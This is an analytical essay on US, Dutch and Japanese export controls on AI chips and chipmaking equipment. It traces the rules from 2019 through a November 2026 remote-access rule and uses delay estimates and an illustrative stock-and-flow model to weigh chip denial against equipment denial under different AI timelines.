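# Controlling AI Chips or Chipmaking Equipment: How Fast Each Acts and How AI Timelines Bear on the Choice

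## AI chips, the machines that make them, and the controls on each

Export controls require a company to obtain a government licence before it ships certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit the computing power that Chinese AI developers can get, and the Netherlands and Japan have added controls of their own. AI developers need computing power both to train a model on large amounts of data and to run the model whenever people use it.

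A government can withhold computing power from a rival in two ways. It can refuse to export AI chips, the processors built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. It can also refuse to export the machines, parts and materials the rival would need to make such chips at home. The first policy is usually called chip denial and the second equipment denial. The United States does both, but with limited resources. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, has a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports. Each tightening also costs exporters revenue and reduces goodwill among allies.

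A common argument is that the choice between controlling chips and controlling chipmaking equipment depends on AI timelines, meaning estimates of when AI will reach some stated level of capability. On this view, denying China chips hurts it immediately but pushes it to make its own, while denying it equipment takes years to have an effect but holds back its whole chip industry. Whether this is right depends on how the industry works and which rules already apply to each part of it.

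### From tool parts to AI models

The supply chain begins with components and materials. Chipmaking tools contain lasers, mirrors, pumps, valves and sensors. Chip factories consume silicon wafers, special gases and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating in which a machine prints a chip's pattern. Japanese firms lead in photoresist and wafers. Germany's Zeiss makes the optics for the most advanced printing machines, and Cymer, an American subsidiary of the Dutch toolmaker ASML, makes light sources for them.

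Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, which add material to a wafer, etch it away and inspect the result. A new factory costs $10–20 billion, and these tools account for 70 to 80 percent of that, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The five leading toolmakers are ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

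The lithography tool, which projects the pattern onto the wafer, is the most important machine for this subject. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography is the older method. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of a much shorter wavelength, so it prints finer lines in a single pass. IAPS reports that only ASML makes EUV machines, which cost up to nearly $400 million each, and that it needed 17 years and €6 billion of research to bring them to market. ASML has never sold one to China.

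A process node is the industry's term for how fine a chip's pattern is. Labels such as "7 nanometre" once described a physical dimension but now name a generation of technology. A smaller number means more transistors on the same area and usually more computing for the same electricity. A factory without EUV can still reach the 7-nanometre node by multipatterning, in which a DUV machine prints one complex layer through several simpler exposures. Taiwan's TSMC made its early 7-nanometre chips this way, and so did SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC's 7-nanometre processor appeared in a Huawei phone in September 2023, when American rules aimed to hold China at 14 to 16 nanometres. *Where the Chips Fall*, a CSIS guide to the controls of 2022 to 2024, treats that phone as the most dramatic sign that the US government had underestimated Chinese workarounds.

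Each extra exposure in multipatterning takes machine time and adds another chance of misaligning the layers, which lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If yield halves, a factory must process twice as many wafers, using twice as much tool time, to make the same number of working chips. A country may therefore be able to make a chip but not in large numbers.

Very few firms own the factories that make advanced AI processors. Nvidia designs its processors with software from companies such as Synopsys and Cadence but has no factory to make them. TSMC manufactures them, along with most of the world's advanced AI processors. Samsung and Intel are the other contenders outside China. Within China, SMIC is the only realistic manufacturer for Huawei, whose Ascend line is the best-known domestic alternative to Nvidia.

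A processor needs memory that can keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips joined by thousands of vertical connections. According to CSIS, it delivers about 3.35 terabytes of data a second, compared with 25 gigabytes for conventional memory. Three companies make nearly all HBM. In 2023, SK Hynix of South Korea held 53 percent of the market, Samsung 38 percent and Micron of the United States 9 percent. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, has estimated that HBM makes up roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip.

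Packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC leads in this step too, with a technique called Chip on Wafer on Substrate. Assemblers, many of them Taiwanese, build the finished chips into servers, which cloud companies and AI developers install in data centres. A leading data centre may hold 100,000 AI chips and cost billions of dollars. The developers that train models on these chips include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. A developer can rent computing power from a data centre on another continent without owning any hardware, and the United States took four years to address this in its rules.

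### How American controls reach foreign goods

Much of this supply chain is outside the United States. ASML ships from the Netherlands, TSMC from Taiwan, and Samsung from South Korea, but US export law still applies to some of their goods.

The Bureau's Export Administration Regulations cover anything of American origin and anything shipped from the United States. They also cover foreign products with enough American content, normally at least 25 percent, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, a law-firm briefing, explains. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods with no American content if they were made directly with American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on American equipment. In 2020 the first Trump administration used this rule to stop TSMC from manufacturing chips that Huawei had designed,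 on the ground that TSMC's production lines ran on American tools.

In December 2024 the Bureau extended the rule to chipmaking tools. It can now apply to any tool that contains even one chip made with American equipment. Since nearly every chip in the world is made that way, CSIS observes that the rule could conceivably cover every chipmaking tool. U.S. officials did not expect Chinese toolmakers to comply. In practice, the rule influences allied companies and the overseas plants of American companies, because they have a great deal to lose.

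Allied governments still set part of the limit. The December 2024 rule spares exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries on a list of 33, so long as the home government applies equivalent controls. If ASML ships a restricted machine from the Netherlands, Dutch law decides; if it ships the machine from elsewhere, American law does. South Korea is not on the list, and its toolmakers answer to Washington even for what they ship from home. (Congress has considered going further with the MATCH Act, which in the reading of Capstone's *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* would force allies to adopt comparable restrictions.)

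Whether a sale is restricted depends as much on the buyer as on the product. A countrywide control requires a licence for every sale of an item to China, whoever buys it. The Bureau reviews most such applications with a "presumption of denial", so the requirement amounts to a ban. A control on named firms applies only to companies on a blacklist, chiefly the Bureau's Entity List. End-use controls fall between the two. They forbid a sale if the seller knows the buyer will use the goods for a listed purpose, such as making advanced chips.

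The United States applies countrywide controls to AI chips and to tools that serve only advanced production. For the many other tools that can make both simple and advanced chips, it has relied on end-use rules and lists of named entities, so that toolmakers can keep selling to Chinese factories that make simple chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* criticizes rules that let sellers ship important equipment to all of China except a few specific entities, and calls for countrywide bans instead.

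The committee has a point about evasion. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others set up shell companies and partner firms to keep buying American equipment and components. In one case, SMIC connected an advanced factory to an ordinary one with an automated overhead track that carried wafers between them. The two were formally separate customers, so a supplier could lawfully sell to the ordinary one. A countrywide ban would close that loophole, though smuggling and purchases through third countries would remain possible.

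### The rules since 2019

The American campaign began in 2019, when the Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List and persuaded the Dutch government to block exports of EUV machines to China. In 2020 it cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories. Broad controls on Chinese AI computing came only in October 2022, in a single rule. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, the rule aimed to cut China off from high-end chips, the design software and equipment needed to make them, and the components needed to build its own equipment. Since then, American governments have had to decide which controls to tighten next and which to give away in negotiations, rather than choose between chips and equipment in the abstract.

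In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security set two thresholds for chips, one for total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of operations per second with their numerical precision, and one for the speed of data exchange between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the capability of its best products but exchanged data slowly enough to remain legal. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, closed this gap by dropping the data-exchange threshold. It also lowered the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 for chips with a high enough performance density, and extended licence requirements to about 40 more countries through which chips might reach China.

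Controls on chipmaking tools tightened alongside those on chips. After American diplomacy, the Netherlands agreed in March 2023 to restrict its most advanced DUV machines, and Japan introduced limits on tools the same year. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) interprets part of the October 2023 US update as an attempt to match the Dutch and Japanese controls. Many Chinese buyers could still buy older DUV machines.

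| Date | Measure | Layer | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Dutch refusal of EUV exports, at American request | Tools | Keeps EUV machines out of China |
| 7 October 2022 | US rule | Chips, design software, tools, components | Restricts AI chips above set thresholds and equipment for advanced factories; bars Americans from supporting such factories |
| 2023 | Dutch and Japanese measures | Tools | Restrict the most advanced DUV machines and other equipment |
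| 17 October 2023 | US rule | Chips, tools | Catches the A800 and H800; adds tools and transit countries |
| 2 December 2024 | US rule | Memory, tools | Bans HBM from the HBM2E generation upward; widens the foreign direct product rule; comes with 140 additions to the Entity List |
| 19 November 2026 | US interim final rule | Computing power in data centres | Requires licences for large-scale remote access by Chinese companies; adds five countries; withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule |

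The United States has loosened some controls as well as tightening others. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

By the mid-2020s, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best AI chips, but they could apparently rent time on them abroad. As a result, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies. Earlier guidance from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had encouraged this. Under that guidance, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026),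 a provider of computing capacity exported nothing because it shipped no product to the user.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reverses earlier policy by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A significant volume is more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 rates about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, under one percent of what a leading data centre holds. The rule adds up the capacity of data centres that work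 as one pool, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several sites.

The November rule also affects chips that are already installed, whereas an ordinary export ban limits only the computing power that a country adds each year. A data centre that was serving Chinese customers above the threshold before the rule was published must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An operator therefore has more reason to comply if it wants Nvidia's next generation of chips than if it already has all the chips it needs.

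The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau considers diversion likely. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for entities that have prior approval. The data-centre control does not cover systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social-media users. A separate part of the rule narrows the ways chip factories and packaging firms can show that a customer's design needs no licence, which makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have advanced chips made abroad.

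Finally, the rule withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Biden administration's plan for a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The withdrawal changes little, since the Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that system. But the Bureau took eighteen months to issue a replacement, and in that time billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*.

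It is unclear how firmly the new rule stands. The Bureau maintains that the October 2023 wording already prohibited these rentals when a Chinese company was the buyer behind the transaction or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deployments contestable. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which fits poorly with the claim that it already had that authority. Companies can file comments until 19 January 2027.

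### The argument from timelines

Few writers set out the whole argument for choosing between chip and equipment controls based on AI timelines. They usually defend part of it and assume the rest. The full argument has five steps, the last of which is a conclusion drawn from the other four.

1. Chip denial acts at once. A chip that never arrives trains no model, so Chinese developers feel the loss as soon as deliveries stop.

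2. Chip denial invites domestic substitution, the replacement of imports with home-made products. Every customer that Nvidia loses becomes a customer for Huawei, and the revenue pays for better chips. ITIF (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, holds that sweeping chip bans have hastened China's rise in this way.

3. Equipment denial acts late. A factory keeps the tools it already has, and years pass before the missing ones show up as missing chips and then as weaker AI. Not everyone who favours equipment controls accepts this: ITIF prefers them partly because it thinks they work quickly.

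4. Equipment denial constrains the whole industry. Without the tools a country cannot make advanced chips in quantity, whoever designs them and however much the state spends. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* offers the counterfactual: with free access to tools, SMIC would probably have outgrown every maker of advanced AI chips except TSMC. IAPS expects China's output of AI chips in 2026 to come to 1 or 2 percent of that of American companies, and credits the equipment controls.

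5. Therefore AI timelines should decide the layer. If powerful AI is two or three years away, deny chips, because equipment controls will come too late to matter. If it is a decade or more away, deny equipment, and perhaps sell chips to weaken the incentive to replace them. International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* treats the choice between those two horizons as the most important question about whether the controls can work. A more sceptical version appears in *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum: on short timelines any policy on chip production comes too late, and on long ones the winner will be whoever gets the most benefit from AI. After an exchange with a commenter its author conceded that export controls on chips probably would matter, and asked for explicit models of how each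 policy relates to timelines.

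## How long a control takes to act: the sources of delay and a worked example

The commenter, Erich Grunewald, based much of his case on separate estimates of how long chip controls and equipment controls would take to affect Chinese AI models. To understand his estimates, we need to distinguish three quantities.

Delay before effect is the time between imposing a control and a measurable loss of computing power or AI capability in the target country. Duration of effect is how long that loss lasts before substitution or evasion offsets it. Severity is the size of the loss while it lasts. A control can do well on one of these and badly on another. If Chinese developers could replace a banned chip within months, the ban would have a short delay and a short duration, even if the loss was severe during those months. The Dutch refusal to sell EUV machines to China took years to have an effect,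 but that effect continues.

The measured delay also depends on whether one tracks lost computing power or lost AI capability. Computing power is lost first, because a developer that gets fewer chips this year can still release the models it trained last year. Timing chip controls by deliveries and equipment controls by finished models will therefore exaggerate the difference in how fast they act.

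### Four parts of the delay

**Enacting the control.** A government choosing between policies has to count the delay from the day it decides to act, so the total includes the time needed to enact a rule, even though the delay strictly runs from the day the rule takes effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security can move fast when it writes a rule itself. Its October 2023 update took effect a month after publication. Congress is slower. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a batch of export control bills in April 2026 while the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, was still going through Congress. Involving allies also adds time, as does rewriting a rule to close a loophole. The Bureau took a year to cover the A800 and H800 chips and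 four years to cover rented computing power, which is longer than a chip factory usually takes to build.

**Running down stockpiles.** Buyers who expect a control can stockpile before it takes effect, as Chinese chipmakers have done with chipmaking tools. A year's supply delays the control's effect by a year. Advance warning during enactment therefore prolongs the delay by giving buyers time to stockpile. A control that takes effect on the day it is announced avoids some of this.

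**Passing through the production chain.** A finished AI chip only needs to be assembled into a server and installed in a data centre. A factory that imports a chipmaking tool must install and tune it, then use it to make and package chips, before it has chips ready for servers.

Training a new model takes months, and so do the experiments before it and the refinement after it. Running an existing model for users takes almost no preparation, so a chip shortage affects a company's capacity to serve users sooner than it affects the quality of its next model.

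### Grunewald's estimates

Grunewald allowed 6 to 12 months to procure and install AI chips and another 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model on them. The total is 12 to 30 months, which he rounded to one or two years, though he expected a quicker effect on deployment. On that estimate, a chip control imposed in 2025 would start to affect Chinese models in 2027.

He based his estimate for equipment on the EUV ban, which dates from 2019. He judged that it was visibly limiting SMIC, and therefore the future supply of Huawei's Ascend chips, as early as 2023, a delay of about four years. He thought new equipment controls imposed in 2025 would begin to affect chip production in the late 2020s and AI systems one to two years later, around 2030. He placed most other products, including high-bandwidth memory and chip design software, somewhere between chips and equipment. Memory fits that ordering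 well because it is joined to the processor at packaging, so a shortage reduces the supply of finished AI chips without first having to prevent a factory from being built.

Grunewald also expected China to lack EUV machines for at least another five years, and plausibly well into the 2030s. He thought that controls adopted now could reduce China's access to computing power into the 2030s or even the 2040s. David Manheim, who wrote the post, accepted the 2027 and 2030 dates but replied that 2030 is too late for anyone who expects powerful AI by then.

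These estimates come from an informed person in a forum discussion, who didn't show much of the reasoning behind them. Published figures on factories and tools allow a rough check of the estimates for equipment.

### Factories and the queue for tools

VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that about 635 new chip factories built worldwide between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The 95 built in China in the last decade of that period averaged 675 days, or about 22 months. These figures exclude time spent on permits and other preparation, and they cover only factories on new sites, whereas leading firms often expand existing ones. Foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC also own most of the large advanced factories in China,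 so the Chinese average is a weaker guide to how fast a purely Chinese firm can build one.

Newer evidence supports this. Semiconductor Digest reported in 2025 that a very large chip factory in Taiwan took about 20 months, according to Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that has helped build nearly 300 chip factories. China and Southeast Asia are nearly as efficient as Taiwan, whereas an American factory takes 38 months from permitting and design to the first wafers.

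Suppose a ban stops tool deliveries in the middle of 2025. A Chinese factory begun that summer would otherwise have started production in the spring of 2027. Adding Grunewald's one to two years from chips to AI systems puts the loss between the spring of 2028 and the spring of 2029. His "around 2030" allows roughly another year for stockpiled tools and for the increase from first wafers to full output, which seems reasonable. But a factory with its building finished and its machines on order would lose production within months, while one that had already received its machines would lose nothing until it wanted to expand.

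The wait for tools has grown much longer since Grunewald wrote. By August 2026, the delivery time for ordinary etching and deposition machines had doubled to 12 months, high-end packaging and testing equipment took more than 18, and imported power supplies for tools took up to 24, according to TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (2026), which relays Chinese and Korean trade reporting. ASML, which makes lithography machines, ended 2025 with a backlog of €38.8 billion, or about 14 months of sales at that year's rate of €32.7 billion, according to its *Strategic report*. The company now expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) adds that some customers are already asking about machines for 2030.

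The wording of the ban determines how much this queue lengthens the delay. Chipmakers order tools during construction, so a 12-month wait fits within a 22-month building project and adds no delay. But if the ban exempts existing orders, restricted machines will keep arriving for a year or two after it takes effect. If it cancels them, the shortage begins immediately, and the seller can easily find another buyer for the machines. The queue also helps Chinese toolmakers. AMEC delivers etching machines in about nine months and Piotech delivers deposition machines in about ten, so a Chinese factory can now get these tools sooner from a domestic supplier than from a typical foreign one.

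### How long installed chips and tools last

How quickly a ban on new deliveries reduces total computing power depends partly on how fast installed chips drop out of use, and people in the industry disagree sharply about that rate.

One pessimist, an unnamed Google architect quoted in *Lifespan of AI Chips* (Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy), estimated that chips last one to two years under the usual heavy load, and three at most. Another, Michael Burry, the investor known for foreseeing the 2008 housing collapse, has accused AI companies of stretching their depreciation schedules and called the practice a common fraud, Fortune (2025) reported. The analyst firm theCUBE Research puts those schedules at around six years for the largest cloud companies, and five for Amazon's servers.

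Pessimists who say that physical wear limits chips to three years at most seem to be wrong. The blogger Sean Goedecke cites a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020. He also cites Google's claim that eight-year-old chips of its own design are running at full use. Both companies have an interest in saying that chips last, but customers can still rent A100 servers, which is hard to reconcile with a three-year maximum.

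Developers stop training the largest AI models on a chip well before it fails. Epoch AI, a research institute, measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest at the time. For the five designs that qualified, starting with Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. Owners switch to newer chips because they do the same work more cheaply. A Chinese company that could not buy the newer chips would probably keep its old hardware longer than an American one.

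Chipmaking tools last far longer than chips. *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023), an article on ASML's website, reports that about 95 percent of the lithography systems the company had sold in the previous 30 years were still in use. ASML measures a machine's life "in decades, not years" and has been buying back and refurbishing a model launched in 1991. The article promotes ASML's refurbishment business, but the contrast with chips is too large for that to matter. If a factory can maintain its tools, denying it more equipment stops its output from growing but does not reduce it.

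### An illustrative stock-and-flow model

A small model can combine these delays. Its unit is a million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The inputs are round numbers chosen to show how the two policies interact over eight years, and the results are not forecasts.

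The starting point is meant to describe a China that can buy freely. China begins with a stock of 2, close to the total implied by Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. A fifth of the stock drops out of use each year, which corresponds to an average life of five years. Imports are 2 a year, and home output is 0.5 in year 1 and grows by 50 percent a year. Both flows are larger than in 2024, when, according to Epoch AI, China legally received about a million Nvidia chips, most of them weakened to comply with the rules, and Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B.

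The rule for each year is:

stock = 0.8 × last year's stock + imports + home output

With no controls, the stock in year 1 is 0.8 × 2 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.1. In year 2 home output rises to 0.75, so the stock is 0.8 × 4.1 + 2 + 0.75 = 6.03.

Chip denial ends imports from year 1. It also raises the growth of home output to 60 percent, because domestic chipmakers gain customers. The total is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 = 2.1 in year 1 and 0.8 × 2.1 + 0.8 = 2.48 in year 2.

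Equipment denial does not affect imports, and it changes nothing for the first three years. From year 4, home output grows by only 10 percent a year, so it rises from 1.125 in year 3 to 1.24 in year 4, instead of to 1.69. If a government imposes both policies, imports end at once, and home output grows by 60 percent a year through year 3 and by 10 percent a year from year 4.

| Year | No controls | Chip denial | Equipment denial | Both |
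|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 3.3 | 7.9 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 9.6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 11.0 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 15.9 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 20.4 | 17.1 | 13.5 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 27.1 | 14.6 | 7.1 |

In the table, chip denial takes effect almost immediately. It reduces China's computing power by 59 percent in year 2 and 44 percent in year 5, but has no effect by year 8. Equipment denial has no effect for three years, then reduces computing power by 12 percent in year 5 and 46 percent in year 8, and the loss is still growing when the table ends. Between years 6 and 7, equipment denial starts to leave China with less computing power than chip denial does.

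That date is based on the chips China has on hand. Counting all the computing China has been able to do since the policy began gives a later date. The yearly stocks through year 8 add up to 74 million H100-equivalent-years under chip denial and 79 million under equipment denial. Equipment denial doesn't produce the lower total until year 9, because chip denial removes so much computing in the early years. Grunewald's 6 to 18 months must be added to any date in the table to get the date when newly trained models are affected.

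Removing the substitution boost delays the crossing by only a year, to between years 7 and 8. If home output grows by 50 percent a year whether or not imports stop, chip denial leaves China with a stock of 18.5 in year 8, compared with 27.1 in the table. Imports of 2 a year can never add more than 10 to the stock, because a fifth of it is lost each year and at 10 the losses equal the deliveries. Chip denial can therefore take away at most 10, while home output compounds without limit. The boost does determine whether China ever recovers the loss. With the boost, China has caught up by year 8 with the stock it would have had without the control, but without the boost it never catches up, though the gap shrinks as a share of its growing stock.

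The disputed lifetime of chips has little effect on the crossing, which stays between years 6 and 7 whether a tenth or a third of the stock drops out each year. If equipment denial slows home output only from year 6, the crossing still comes just before year 7. The growth of home output matters more. If it is 30 percent without controls and 40 percent under chip denial, the crossing moves to between years 8 and 9.

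### What the model leaves out

The model's least realistic assumption is probably that China's chip imports stay fixed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 and that new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. If China had been free to buy chips, it would surely have bought more each year. If its imports grow by 30 percent a year, equipment denial overtakes chip denial only between years 9 and 10. So as long as the world's chip supply keeps growing quickly, selling chips while withholding tools is a weaker policy than the table suggests.

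The model also leaves out chip quality. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips in 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a top chip does about eleven times as much work after five years. The model treats eleven old chips as equal to one new one, but the old chips need far more electricity, space and cabling, and training a single model across them is harder. A rival cut off from imports therefore falls behind in quality even when its total computing power looks adequate. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues also calculated that the best chip China was allowed to buy was 23.6 times slower than the best one on the open market, and that recent changes to American policy could reduce that gap to 3.54 times.

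The model assumes that chip denial stops every import, but some chips get through real bans. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025 (90 percent range). A steady leak of 0.3 million a year would raise the stock under chip denial from 2.5 million to 3.0 million in year 2 and from 7.0 million to 8.0 million in year 5. This would weaken the policy's effect but not change its pattern over time.

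Rented computing power could matter far more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount Chinese companies might be accessing through cloud services at between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents, or from a third of the model's starting stock to more than four times that stock. If the true figure were anywhere near the top of that range, a ban on chip exports alone would have had little effect on what Chinese developers could train. The American rule of November 2026 targets this gap, but nobody has a good measurement of its size.

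In the chip-denial column, China has free access to foreign tools, which it has not had since 2019, and its home output grows 27-fold in seven years, to 13.4 million H100-equivalents a year. Since the United States and its allies already restrict both layers, China's actual position is closer to the last column, with leaks. The model also counts China's stock by itself, although much of the argument is about its position relative to the United States. If China's stock doubled while the American one tripled, the table would show only the growth, even though China had fallen further behind in relative terms. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nothing was smuggled, the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China that year.

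## Does denying finished chips act at once?

A government can stop legal chip deliveries within weeks. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20, a processor Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In its next fiscal quarter Nvidia sold no H20s in China, and its sales of the chip fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

By then the controls on AI chips were two and a half years old. For most of that time Nvidia could legally sell a capable chip to China. Chinese companies had also bought chips in advance, and those chips kept working. Denying chips cuts deliveries at once if the ban covers the chips that buyers want, but the October 2022 ban left them good alternatives.

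### The chips just under the thresholds

According to CSIS, Nvidia's A800 and H800 stayed legal because they exchanged data with other chips at 400 and 300 gigabytes a second, below the October 2022 limit of 600. The H800 otherwise matched the banned H100. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by two researchers at the American research organisation RAND, says that the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month but did not correct it until October 2023. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned Nvidia that she would control any chip it redesigned around a threshold again "the very next day".

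Nvidia then designed the H20, which the government took more than a year to restrict. An H100 does 6.7 times as much computation as an H20, according to RAND. But the H20 has more memory, with 96 gigabytes to the H100's usual 80 (Gupta, Walker and Reddie 2024, *Whack-a-Chip*, University of California, Berkeley). Training a model depends mainly on arithmetic, while answering users often depends more on how fast a chip can move data through its memory. The H20 was therefore poor for training but reasonable for serving users. Epoch AI reports that Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the April 2025 restriction and got the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, which works out to roughly 1.5 million H20s.

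| Gap | Opened | Closed | What China gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | 7 October 2022 | 17 November 2023 | About 790,000 chips |
| H20 | 2024 | April 2025 | About 1.5 million chips |
| H20, after Washington lifted the restriction | July 2025 | Soon afterwards, by the Chinese government | Very little |
| Rented computing power abroad | October 2022 | November 2026 | Unknown |

The figure for the A800 and H800 comes from CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which draws on data from SemiAnalysis.

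Some companies had stocked up before the restrictions began. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had already bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, according to RAND. It later trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on Nvidia's H800s.

Chips that a buyer has already installed make up a smaller share of the world's AI computing power every year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total AI computing power grows at that rate, a country that holds 10 percent of it and then buys nothing will hold 4 percent after one year and 1.6 percent after two, even if none of its chips fail.

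These dates affect how to read the record. China lost legal access to a first-rate training chip in November 2023. Grunewald allowed 12 to 30 months between losing access to chips and producing weaker models, which puts the first effect on training somewhere between November 2024 and May 2026. For the H20, the same lag gives April 2026 to October 2027. In January 2025, only two months into the earlier window, DeepSeek released R1, the model that convinced many people that the controls had failed.

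### How much computing power China has

No government publishes a count of China's AI chips. The available estimates use different methods and sometimes different units.

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and data on Chinese production instead. It estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. According to Epoch AI's data on chip owners, Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, which implies a world total of around 20 million. If the shares since 2022 also held at the end of 2025, the United States would have about 14 million and China about 2 million.

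ChinaTalk reached a higher figure, 2.7 million, by adding up shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and the Western cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's total leaves out rented capacity, which may explain much of the difference.

A companion article by another ChinaTalk analyst estimates how many AI chips China has from the work they do. It estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and similar uses require the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running constantly. Because chips that serve users sit idle nearly half the time, China needs about 431,000 for this work. Training requires another 128,000, which brings the minimum to about 558,000. The analyst then assumes that only 20 percent of all Chinese AI chips are in use at any moment, which implies a total of 2.8 million. Assuming 30 percent gives 1.9 million, and 10 percent gives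 5.6 million.

The last step of the demand-side estimate seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes idle chips. On the article's own inputs, about 270,000 H100-equivalents are running at an average moment, and dividing that by 20 percent gives only 1.4 million, well short of the other estimate's 2.7 million. The demand-side estimate therefore only weakly supports the other one, and its author warns that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

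| Estimate | China | United States | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, smuggling study | About 2 million H100-equivalents | Not given | Smuggled chips as a share of the national total |
| Epoch AI, import data | About 10% of the world's total | 72% | Customs records and Chinese production |
| ChinaTalk, supply | 2.7 million H100-equivalents | Not given | Chips counted by source, plus rented capacity |
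| ChinaTalk, demand | 1.9 to 5.6 million H100-equivalents | Not given | Workloads, scaled up for idle chips |
| CSIS | 4.6 million chips | 14.3 million chips | Projected deliveries to the end of 2025 |

CSIS finds a gap of only three to one because it counts chips without adjusting for their power, so an H20 counts as much as an H100. CSIS also made its projection before it was clear how few H20s China would receive in 2025, and it left out smuggled chips. Any of these figures could be too low. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data on verified Chinese AI systems as a lower bound because China discloses little.

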